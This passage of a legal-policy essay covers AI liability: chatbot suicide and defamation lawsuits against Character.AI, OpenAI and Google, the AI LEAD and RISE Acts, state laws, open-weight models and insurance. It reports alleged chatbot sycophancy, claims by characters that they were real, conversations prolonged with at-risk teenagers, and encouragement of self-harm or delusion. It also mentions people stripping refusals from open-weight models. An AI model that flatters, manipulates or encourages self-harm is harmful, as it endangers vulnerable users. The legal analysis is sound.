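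Victims respond by suing over chatbot features. The plaintiffs' petition in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) lists a memory that stores intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, heightened sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering users), and a tendency to prolong conversations. Courts had already examined social media function by function in the addiction cases, and Chambers describes the chatbot rulings as extending that approach.

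Features are harder to separate from words in a chatbot than in a social network. A company can switch off a chatbot's memory without choosing what it will say. But a complaint that the chatbot should have urged a boy to get help is about its words, and most of a language model's design determines how it chooses words. The victims' best examples of features are therefore safeguards that don't depend on any particular answer, such as checking ages, ending a dangerous conversation or bringing in a person.

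In defamation cases, it is the victims who want courts to treat AI output as speech. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false statements by its Bard chatbot, including accusations of sexual assault. Courts could allow both product and defamation claims against companies by treating the system as a product and its words as the company's statements.

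### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app that lets people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out what his mother, Megan Garcia, alleged. Sewell talked mostly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones* and came to feel he was in love with one of them. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the chatbot.

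Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before anyone had presented evidence, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. On 21 May 2025, the judge let most of the case continue.

The judge rejected the argument that software cannot be a product because it is intangible, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. She held that the app was a product as long as the alleged defect lay in its design and not in the ideas or expressions within it (Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*). Garcia could therefore challenge how the characters imitated people by saying "Uhm", appearing to type their replies and often insisting that they were real.

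The companies also argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred every claim. The judge agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she left open whether the chatbots' output was speech. She said the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" would qualify. They had compared the chatbots to characters in video games, which have constitutional protection, without saying what made them alike.

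The free speech group FIRE called this approach too narrow and dismissive in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), and urged the court to allow an immediate appeal. The judge refused, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). FIRE has a point, because people get ideas and stories from chatbots much as they do from books and games. But even if the output is speech, that would not protect the companies from every claim, since defamation law, for example, imposes liability for speech.

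### Google as the maker of a component

The ruling on Google is the most relevant to how companies share liability. Character Technologies' founders had worked at Google until 2021 on LaMDA, a chatbot model that Google declined to release, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google later provided their company with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it made a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

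Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. It is also liable if it takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration makes the product defective. Google replied that it had supplied no proprietary component and had not helped to integrate one.

The judge allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to continue because Garcia alleged that the app's underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google" and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. The judge accepted that Google would not be a component maker merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. The judge contrasted Garcia's allegations with an earlier case, in which a supplier's work with a carmaker to design car seats did not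 count as substantial participation.

The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia pointed to research by Google employees on the dangers of its models. Google's services were also tailored to one customer, unlike those of a social network that anyone can join.

A developer that sells access to its model is more clearly a component maker than Google was, so the ruling could give developers a reason to make their models safer before supplying them. But it could also discourage them from helping customers integrate models safely, because that help may count as taking a "substantial part" in the product. It could discourage them from studying their models' dangers too, because doing so produces evidence that they knew about them. Kraakman described the same trade-off for firms that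 monitor their staff.

A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). None of the cases reached trial, so no court decided whether the app was defective or whether Google had supplied part of it. Other judges can follow the 2025 ruling, but it does not bind them.

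### Raine and the later suits

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI treats those warnings as evidence of care, but the parents can argue that a system able to detect the danger so often should have ended the conversations.

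Seven more suits followed in November 2025. One, *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, concerns a 23-year-old man and combines claims of design defect and failure to warn. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that his parents blame ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o. This type of claim lets a court examine each release as a separate decision.

In February 2026, a California judge ordered the coordination of 12 cases, including *Raine* and *Shamblin*, and paused them until a single judge could take over. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Coordination avoids repeated work and conflicting rulings, but it delayed the earliest case.

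| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT contributed to a 16-year-old's suicide | Coordinated in San Francisco, February 2026 |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother | Coordinated with *Raine* |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* | ChatGPT contributed to the same man's suicide | Federal judge refused to pause or dismiss it, April 2026 |
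| *Gavalas v. Google* | Gemini contributed to a man's suicide | Google asked the court to dismiss it, May 2026 |
| Suit over the Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss it, September 2026 |

In *Lyons*, OpenAI wanted the federal court to defer to the state case about the mother's death. The judge found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, because it is about a killing and the federal case is about a suicide (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). According to Courthouse News, he also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. His order did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

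The mother's case and the Florida shooting are closer to the nurse's situation than the other suits, because in both a user deliberately harmed somebody else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts accept this defence, companies will have a much stronger reason to protect their users than to protect the people their users might hurt.

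*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix (2026)) reports that lawyers filed four more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 and expected them to join the coordinated cases. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law (2026)). In another October case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that she died after ChatGPT planned a reduction in her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Because that complaint is about the content of advice, OpenAI has a better argument that the alleged defect is in information and not in design.

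Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida's suit in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly claim that OpenAI described its products as safe when they were harmful. The states can win on that claim without proving that ChatGPT is a product. But a company could reduce this risk by promising less, while it can avoid a design claim only by changing the design or withdrawing the product.

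### The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act

Two U.S. Senate bills would replace some of this uncertainty with federal rules. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would treat AI systems as products. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *RISE Act of 2025*, which would protect developers when professionals use their tools.

| Issue | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
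| Harm covered | Injury, property damage, distress, and financial or reputational harm | Errors in AI that a licensed professional uses for a client |
| Developer | Liable for careless design, poor warnings, broken promises or a defective product | Immune if it publishes the required documents and is not reckless |
| Deployer | Liable if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system, or sometimes if the developer cannot pay | Professionals remain responsible for their advice |
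| Contract waivers | Unenforceable | Not addressed |
| State law | States may protect people more strongly | Overridden where the immunity applies |
| Earlier conduct | Covered if the victim sues after the bill becomes law | Not covered if before December 2025 |

Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would be strictly liable for a defective product that was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, even if it had taken "all possible care". A victim could also sue for negligence, but she would then have to identify a reasonable alternative design unless the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill is unclear on whether this requirement also applies to strict liability. If it does, the two kinds of claim would often have the same result.

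The bill defines design to include training data, testing and unexpected behaviour, so a developer could not defend itself by saying it never planned for its chatbot to encourage self-harm. Breaking a safety rule would make the system defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses, but obeying the rule would not be a complete defence.

A deployer would be liable for harm caused by its own changes to the system or its misuse of it. If it used the system as the developer intended, a court would normally dismiss the claim against it, as long as the developer was in court and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place. The deployer could then seek reimbursement from the developer, but it would recover little from an insolvent one.

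This gives an app company a reason to buy its model from a solvent developer that American courts can reach. Foreign developers would also have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. But the bill counts private users as deployers. Read literally, it could make someone who uses a foreign chatbot at home liable in place of the chatbot's developer, which the bill's sponsors almost certainly did not intend.

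Under the bill, developers could not use contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, and neither party could do so in terms of use. A clause requiring families to use private arbitration would probably be unenforceable. The bill doesn't clearly prevent a developer from charging a deployer more or asking it to reimburse damages, so the two could still negotiate over who ultimately pays.

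The bill's rules on modification fit open-weight models poorly. A change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and developers who publish weights know that some people will remove the model's refusals. A victim could therefore argue that the original developer remains liable for the altered model, while the person who altered it is not covered by this part of the bill.

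Supporters of the AI LEAD Act include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*). Both have a professional interest in such lawsuits, and the Center represents families suing OpenAI. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that applying the bill to past harm may be unfair and raise constitutional problems. Retroactive liability can compensate people who were injured in the past, but it cannot change the precautions companies took then. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as introduced, with no further progress.

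The RISE Act would give developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. Before launch, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the training data, tests and limitations, and a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the system's answers. The developer could remove trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each removal. It would also have to tell professionals how the system tends to fail.

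The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose the immunity only for later harm that the delay caused.

Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool that gives the wrong dose, and a patient is injured. If the developer had met the conditions, the patient could sue only the doctor, and would have to show that the doctor was careless. If the doctor had checked the answer sensibly and still missed the error, the doctor would owe nothing and the patient would bear the loss. The doctor would have a strong reason to check, but the developer would save nothing in damages by making the tool more accurate, unless it was reckless. It might still improve the tool to win customers, who could compare the published documents.

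The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) stresses that the bill does not grant blanket immunity and that professionals already have a duty to verify what they tell clients. This argument is reasonable when a professional can detect the AI's errors, but weaker when the AI outperforms the professional, because a doctor, for example, may then have no good way to tell which answers are wrong.

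### State laws and federal pre-emption

States have moved faster than Congress. All 50 considered AI bills in 2025, and 38 enacted about 100 measures in total, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Only a few of these measures specify who is liable for an injury.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new claim, and defendants can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. People injured by a violation, such as the lack of this procedure, can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

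An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit liability instead. It would protect developers of the most advanced models from claims over disasters, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported it. The bill would reward publishing a report more than acting on it, and it places no comparable demands on deployers. Liability is already a weak incentive to prevent disasters on this scale, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns, but removing it would leave prevention even more to regulators. The bill would not affect the nurse's case or the teenager's, because each has only one victim.

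The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. In April 2026, the department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI, according to *Law and Technology*, an anonymous tracker. That law concerns decisions such as hiring, not injuries.

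In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that place undue burdens on AI. It recommended, among other things, barring states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Congress does not appear to have adopted this recommendation. Such a rule could protect the companies in the nurse's case without blocking the teenager's claim, since he did nothing unlawful. Its effect would depend largely on whether "penalise" included ordinary damages.

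The Senate's two liability bills take opposite approaches to state law. The AI LEAD Act would set a minimum that states could exceed. The RISE Act would override state claims against developers who qualify for immunity, except for claims such as fraud.

### The two examples under the AI LEAD Act

The nurse would do much better under the AI LEAD Act than under ordinary product liability, which mainly covers physical injury and property damage. The bill covers financial and reputational harm, so her lost salary would count. It would not make the social network liable merely for hosting the video, and it does not amend Section 230.

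The man would be a deployer because he used the app himself. He would be liable if he intentionally used it contrary to its intended purpose, for example by making a fake of a real person when the company prohibited that. If the company had advertised the app for making such fakes, his use might not count as misuse under the bill, although the nurse could still sue him for defamation.

The app company designed the app, so it would probably be a developer under the bill and could not have the claim dismissed as a mere deployer. The nurse could argue that the company should have required proof of consent before imitating a real person, or put a visible label on every video. The company would reply that the man's decision to lie was the real cause. The bill covers foreseeable misuse, but she would still have to persuade a court that the link between the app's design and her harm was direct enough.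 Her claim against the separate developer of the model would be weaker, because she would have to show that the model itself was defective.

She might also have trouble collecting. In the earlier division of blame, a court holds the man 80 percent responsible and the two companies 20 percent. The bill makes a developer and a deployer who share the blame "jointly and severally liable", but only for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Read literally, this would let her collect only that 20 percent from the companies, and she would have to seek the rest from a man with no money.

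The teenager's family would have a simpler claim. The bill covers his injury, presumes that the danger was not obvious to someone under 18, and pauses the four-year deadline for suing until he is an adult. The company could not rely on a waiver in its terms of use. The family would still have to prove that the chatbot's design caused the harm. They could point to an alternative design that stopped romantic role-play with minors or brought in a person when he described a crisis.

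If one company trained the model and another built the chatbot, liability would depend partly on the developer's terms of use. A developer whose terms allowed companion chatbots would struggle to argue that the app misused its model. Prohibiting them would shift more of the liability to an app company that ignored the ban. But the developer would still be liable for foreseeable misuse of a defective model, so it would have a reason to enforce the ban.

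In the earlier numerical example, the filter paid for itself once 18.75 percent of victims recovered their losses. The AI LEAD Act covers reputational harm, so that calculation would apply to fake confessions as well as to self-harm. The bill would also let courts award legal fees and let victims sue as a group, which should raise the share who recover.

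## The argument for making the developer pay first, and the objections

Under a developer-first rule, a victim could collect full damages from the company that trained the model, and that company could then try to recover some of the money from the deployer or the user. The argument for the rule has four premises:

1. The developer can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else.
2. The harm is foreseeable, and it results from the developer's choices as well as the user's.
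3. The developer can pay.
4. The cost would not fall mainly on useful or open work.

Each premise holds for some AI harms and fails for others.

### Preventing the harm cheaply

A developer can remove dangerous material from its training data once, and every app that uses the model then benefits. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with text about dangerous biology. They trained several small language models from scratch, some without that text. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used in training and did not measurably harm the models' other abilities. When the researchers tried to train the missing knowledge back in, the filtered models resisted more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training.

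An app company could not filter the training data without training its own model. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool, so a deployer that connects a model to the internet also has to take care.

Filtering works less well when the harm comes from combining ordinary things. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) studied a proposal to stop models from generating abuse images by removing pictures of children from their training data. They concluded that current filters give limited protection in closed models and none in open-weight ones, and that filtering also makes a model worse at generating harmless pictures.

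The nurse's fake confession consists of a face, a voice and everyday words, and a video model that had learned none of these would be useless. The app company could probably take the cheapest precautions in her case, by checking that the person shown has agreed or by putting a visible label on every video.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still influence those precautions. It can require consent checks in its contract with the app company, test whether the app performs them, and cut the app off if it doesn't. A developer that publishes the weights has to rely on the safeguards it built into the model before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that major developers now use techniques meant to make open models resist tampering, but how well these work against real attacks is uncertain. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management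 Framework* (2026), some newer approaches look promising, but nobody has demonstrated them on the largest models.

Sometimes a party other than the developer, deployer, host or user is best placed to act. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the businesses that make intimate deepfakes possible. Sites where developers share models carry almost 35,000 altered versions for making deepfakes, most of them sexual. Undressing apps also need cloud servers, domain names, log-in services and payment companies, and by one estimate this part of the economy amounts to more than $36 million. A card company that drops an undressing app may prevent more harm per dollar than the developer of the image model the app uses.

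### Foreseeing the harm

Before releasing a model, developers try to make it misbehave, a practice called red teaming. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) lists what testers commonly look for, including false accusations, encouragement of self-harm and help with crimes. A developer that has tested its chatbot for encouragement of self-harm can't easily claim that a teenager's injury was unforeseeable. The developer also chose the training data and decided when the model was safe enough to release. As Lawfare explains, developers in the United States already owe a duty of care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, not only to people who have a contract with them.

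Foreseeability is a difficult basis for liability because almost any misuse is foreseeable in general terms. The developer of a video model knows that some people will use it to fake confessions, but it doesn't know who they are or whom they will target. If general awareness were enough, the maker of a word processor would be liable for blackmail letters written with it. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, names foreseeability as one of the main challenges for AI liability, along with proximate cause, the requirement of a close enough link between conduct and injury.

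A liability rule that drives a tool off the market prevents its harmless uses as well as its harmful ones, so the share of use that is harmful matters. Suppose one in 100,000 videos from a general model is a harmful fake, compared with nine in ten images from an undressing app. Driving out the general model would lose 99,999 harmless videos for each harmful one prevented, while driving out the app would lose one harmless image for every nine harmful ones prevented. The app's maker also decided what the app was for, so it can hardly blame the intentions of individual customers.

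The developer of the image model inside the undressing app is harder to judge. Anyone who releases an open image model can foresee that people will make deepfake versions of it, because so many are already online. But the developer may have no way to prevent this except by withholding the model.

Henderson and colleagues focus mainly on false statements that a model makes up. Under American defamation law, a company may be liable if it knows its model keeps repeating a particular falsehood, but knowing that the model sometimes makes things up may not be enough, particularly if the victim is a public figure. Looking for problems can count against a company, as it can for firms that monitor their staff, and so can using human feedback to correct them.

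One proposed solution is to ignore what the company knew and ask whether it used standard practices for reducing false statements. Companies that followed agreed best practices would have a safe harbour. Those practices might include responding to reports of a persistent error, or limiting what a model says on sensitive subjects such as medicine.

This would reward companies for investigating their models, but an industry that wrote its own standards might set them low. The proposal fits accusations that a model invents by accident, like ChatGPT's about the radio host Mark Walters, better than it fits the nurse's video. The man supplied the lie in her case, and Henderson and colleagues think that users who deliberately prompt a false statement face a greater risk of liability than companies do.

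### Character.AI and the ability to pay

The largest developers could pay most awards, but Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

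The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing. Its monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million, about half of the computing bill alone. By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company says legal costs contributed to its failure, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

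It is hard to be more exact because the filings on the January settlements gave no amounts, according to Fortune (2026). They also contained no admission of liability. At the end of July, settlements with young people in Colorado still needed judges' approval, according to a notice to the courts reported in MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). Anyone still waiting for settlement money when a company files for bankruptcy normally has to compete with its other creditors.

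People with later claims may do worse. In November, Character Technologies signed a contract to sell its platform to Smirks and Pangs for $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract required a court order finding the buyer not liable for users' pre-sale interactions with Character.AI. Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of Character Technologies' intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The hearing on both sales is due on 7 and 8 December.

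If the final order protects the buyer in this way, anyone a chatbot harmed before the sale could sue only what remains of the old company, or another defendant such as Google. The two bids total about $52 million, which has to cover the costs of the bankruptcy as well as the debts. Courts protect buyers because a company that comes with unknown lawsuits would sell for less, leaving less for everyone it owes. But the business can then continue while the people it injured recover very little.

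A family may recover more from a weaker claim against a wealthy developer than from a stronger one against a failing app company, which supports letting victims sue developers directly. But the developer is not always easy to reach. Character.AI had been cutting costs by adapting open-weight models instead of training its own, and the original developer of an open-weight model may not know that a particular app uses it.

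Many developers have far less money than Character.AI had. Presumably, most of those who made the thousands of deepfake versions of open models are individuals, and some are known only by a username. A victim who can't find or collect from the person who altered a model would have to sue the company that released the original. That company may be able to pay, but it had the least control over what happened.

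### Insurance and indemnities

Compulsory insurance could make developers pay for risks that exceed their assets. Harvard College's notice of a February 2026 talk by Gabriel Weil describes insurance requirements that would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

In the earlier example of a single disaster, an insurer that covered only the expected loss in its price would charge a developer 1,000 without the filter and 200 with it. The filter costs 150, so even a developer with few assets would build it. But if the insurer can't tell whether the filter works, it will charge the same price either way, and the developer will have no reason to build it.

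Insurers may not want this business. Some have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, while a few specialists sell separate cover. Insurers have few past claims to base prices on, and a flaw in one popular model could lead to claims against thousands of companies at once. Companies with little to lose also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because it would mainly protect their victims. And insurance normally excludes deliberate wrongdoing, so a policy held by the man with the video app would not pay the nurse. Lior is more hopeful and sees a role for insurance in getting policyholders to use AI safely while regulators work out their approach.

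Developers can also pass losses to their customers through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Suppose an app company has promised to reimburse the developer in the first filter example, where the harm is 1,000 without the filter and 200 with it. If the app company can afford to pay in full, the developer saves nothing by building the filter, but the app company saves 800, so it should be willing to pay the developer 150 to build it. If the app company owns only 100, the developer bears 900 without the filter and 100 with it, so it builds the filter to reduce its own losses.

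Indemnities are therefore most likely to weaken safety when the app company has money but knows little about the model. It may accept the developer's standard terms without realising that a filter is missing, and then pay for harm it could have prevented by bargaining for one.

### Disasters that no company could pay for

Weil wants strict liability for the most advanced AI systems. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing them to blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities. He argues in an essay for LawAI, a legal research institute, that under this rule society would not have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is. Developers who believed their models were safe could release them, and would pay if they were wrong. The rule would also use developers' expertise, which governments mostly lack.

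This does not work for a disaster so large that the developer could never pay the damages, which Weil calls an uninsurable risk. He proposes that courts award punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation, after a smaller accident that could have been much larger. AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes such accidents as "nearly catastrophic".

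Suppose a model could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, and its developer has $50 billion in assets. The developer has no financial reason to worry about the other $950 billion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, that uncovered loss has an expected cost of $950 million a year. If near misses happen once every ten years on average, punitive damages of $9.5 billion for each one would make the developer bear that expected cost. Other assumptions give very different awards.

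| Yearly chance of disaster | Yearly chance of a near miss | Punitive award needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | $9.5 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | $950 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $95 billion |

If two estimates of the chance of disaster differ tenfold, the awards do too. Weil acknowledges in a commentary for LawAI that it is formidably hard to estimate the size of a catastrophe that has not happened. In the last row, the award is more than the developer owns, so the method no longer works. Weil accepts this limit too, writing again for LawAI that liability handles uninsurable risks badly when there is unlikely to be any warning. Liability also can't make a leading lab pay for a race in which its progress pushes rivals to be less careful.

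American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely go far above nine times the victim's compensation. If a near miss caused $10 million of harm, a punitive award of $9.5 billion would be 950 times that amount. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that lawmakers could send part of the award to a public fund for AI safety, to avoid giving one victim such a windfall. The developer would still pay the same amount.

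In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil describes his proposals as much more controversial than his account of current law, and says most critics doubt either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that the proposals are politically realistic. The proposals would do little for the nurse, because a fake confession is not an early sign of a catastrophe and the comparison with blasting was not meant for video apps.

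### The cost to useful and open work

Strict liability takes no account of a model's benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. This is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for general-purpose models, since a court deciding whether a developer was careless can weigh those benefits against the risks.

Henderson and colleagues also reject strict liability for false AI speech, because they think it could shut down a promising industry. They add that even a more limited rule can encourage the wrong kind of safety. A company can't know in advance what its chatbot will say about every living person, so it might train the chatbot to say only nice things about people, or nothing at all. Users might then fail to learn important facts, such as that someone is a sexual predator.

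Supporters of strict liability can reply that the price should include the cost of the harm, as in Shavell's example of taxi fares. This is a good answer for a service with paying customers, but an open-weight developer often has none.

O'Brien and colleagues list transparency, open research and decentralised access among the benefits of open weights. Several of them work at EleutherAI, which publishes its models openly. A developer that had to pay for the harm done with every altered copy would probably stop publishing weights, and a few companies that sell access would then control more of the technology.

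A negligence rule could avoid this by requiring only precautions that are possible before release, such as filtering the training data or having the developer attack its own model first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI did the latter with its gpt-oss open-weight models and reported that versions retrained for harmful purposes did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Only developers that skipped such steps would be liable. The drawback is that people harmed by an altered copy of a carefully made model would have no claim against its developer.

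Developers of open models can also argue that their model made little difference because similar ones were already available. This is plausible for the tenth image generator of roughly the same quality. It is much weaker for the most capable open model of its time, even though closed models are usually better, because closed models come with filters and monitoring that users can't remove. Courts should also be wary of the defence in general, because if ten developers release similar models and each points to the other nine, none of them pays.

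Dean Ball, a policy writer, would rely less on lawsuits. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who choose to take part. In return, these developers would gain protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. A certifier can require precautions before anyone gets hurt, and certification doesn't depend on a jury understanding how a model works.

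The nurse could not sue a certified developer for what the man did, so whether the model had a filter against fake confessions would depend on the certifier. The teenager's family might keep their claim, since he didn't misuse the chatbot in any ordinary sense.

Ball's plan still needs a credible threat of lawsuits, because developers who expect to win in court have little to gain from protection from them. The certifiers would depend on developers for their income and might compete by being lenient, so the government would have to watch them closely. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht supports Ball's overall vision but sees limits in how the plan handles transformative AI and in the role it gives to liability.

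### Deployer first, user first, or everyone

Making the developer pay first works best for flaws that appear in every app built on a model, such as dangerous knowledge or a tendency to encourage self-harm in long conversations. A thousand deployers could each pay for a small share of the harm, but none of them could fix the model.

The case for making the deployer pay first is strongest when the harm comes from how a business uses AI. A clinic that lets a chatbot advise patients decides whether a doctor checks the answers. Lior suggests extending employers' vicarious liability (*respondeat superior*) to AI. A company that replaced a clerk with an AI agent would then be liable for the agent's mistakes, as it was for the clerk's. Without such a rule, companies could reduce their liability by replacing people with software. Bertolini's proposal for a single liable operator rests on similar reasoning.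 The main weakness is that many deployers are too small to pay damages, and few can inspect the models they buy.

Making the user pay first is fairest for deliberate harm done with a general tool, because the user knows the truth, picks the victim and can avoid the harm by not doing it. It works well if, say, an established company fakes a rival's confession to fraud. Making the developer pay instead would raise prices for honest customers because of other people's malice. Henderson and colleagues think users may also be liable if they share an AI's claim as true while knowing it could be made up. But user-first liability gives the nurse very little, because the man has no money, and it makes no sense for the teenager, who was both the user and the victim.

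The remaining option is joint and several liability for every company that contributed. This suits serious injuries where the family can't tell whether the fault lay in the model, the app's instructions or both. The companies spend more on lawyers, and one that contributed little may pay most of the award. That share is easier to justify for a developer that could have checked its customers than for a small supplier of one component.

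Sometimes a victim can't identify the model, for example when a fraudster clones someone's voice with one of several tools and leaves no trace of which one. Market-share liability would divide the loss among the companies according to their shares of the market. If three companies had 60, 30 and 10 percent of the market, they would pay €60,000, €30,000 and €10,000 of a €100,000 loss. American courts developed this rule for a drug that many companies had sold in the same form. Lior thinks it could be useful for AI, although courts and scholars have mostly rejected or neglected it.

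AI models differ far more than those pills did. If the largest company has an excellent filter and the smallest has none, the largest still pays the most, and improving its filter would not reduce its share. The rule therefore compensates victims but gives companies little reason to make their models safer. A court could correct this by increasing the shares of companies whose safeguards fail more often in independent tests. A better filter would then lower a company's payments.

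## What host liability has done to moderation

Legislators make hosts liable so that harmful material comes down sooner. Most studies measure either whether this protects victims or how much lawful material hosts also remove, but not both.

### Two ways to report the same picture

The clearest evidence that legal pressure speeds up removal comes from an experiment on X. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues used AI to generate nude pictures of five fictional women. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts. Posing as the women, they reported 25 posts as copyright infringement and the other 25 as non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules prohibit.

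X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright within about 25 hours, and took 20 hours on average. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts behind them. In three weeks it removed none of the posts reported as non-consensual nudity, and the accounts that posted them faced no consequences.

The likely reason is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law behind copyright notices. A host that ignores a valid notice can lose its safe harbour, whereas X took no comparable risk by ignoring the other reports.

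X seems to have handled the copyright reports in batches, because each woman's pictures disappeared within minutes of each other. The 25 removals may therefore reflect only about five decisions. Even so, if the type of report made no difference, five removals for one type and five refusals for the other would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

The experiment has more serious limits. It covered one platform, and the posts averaged only eight views, so X might react differently to a picture that is spreading. The two forms also differ in more than legal force, since the copyright form requires a street address, a link to the original and a legal statement, while the nudity form requires official identification. X receives well over 100,000 copyright notices a year, so it may simply have a better-run department for them, though that department presumably exists because of the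 law.

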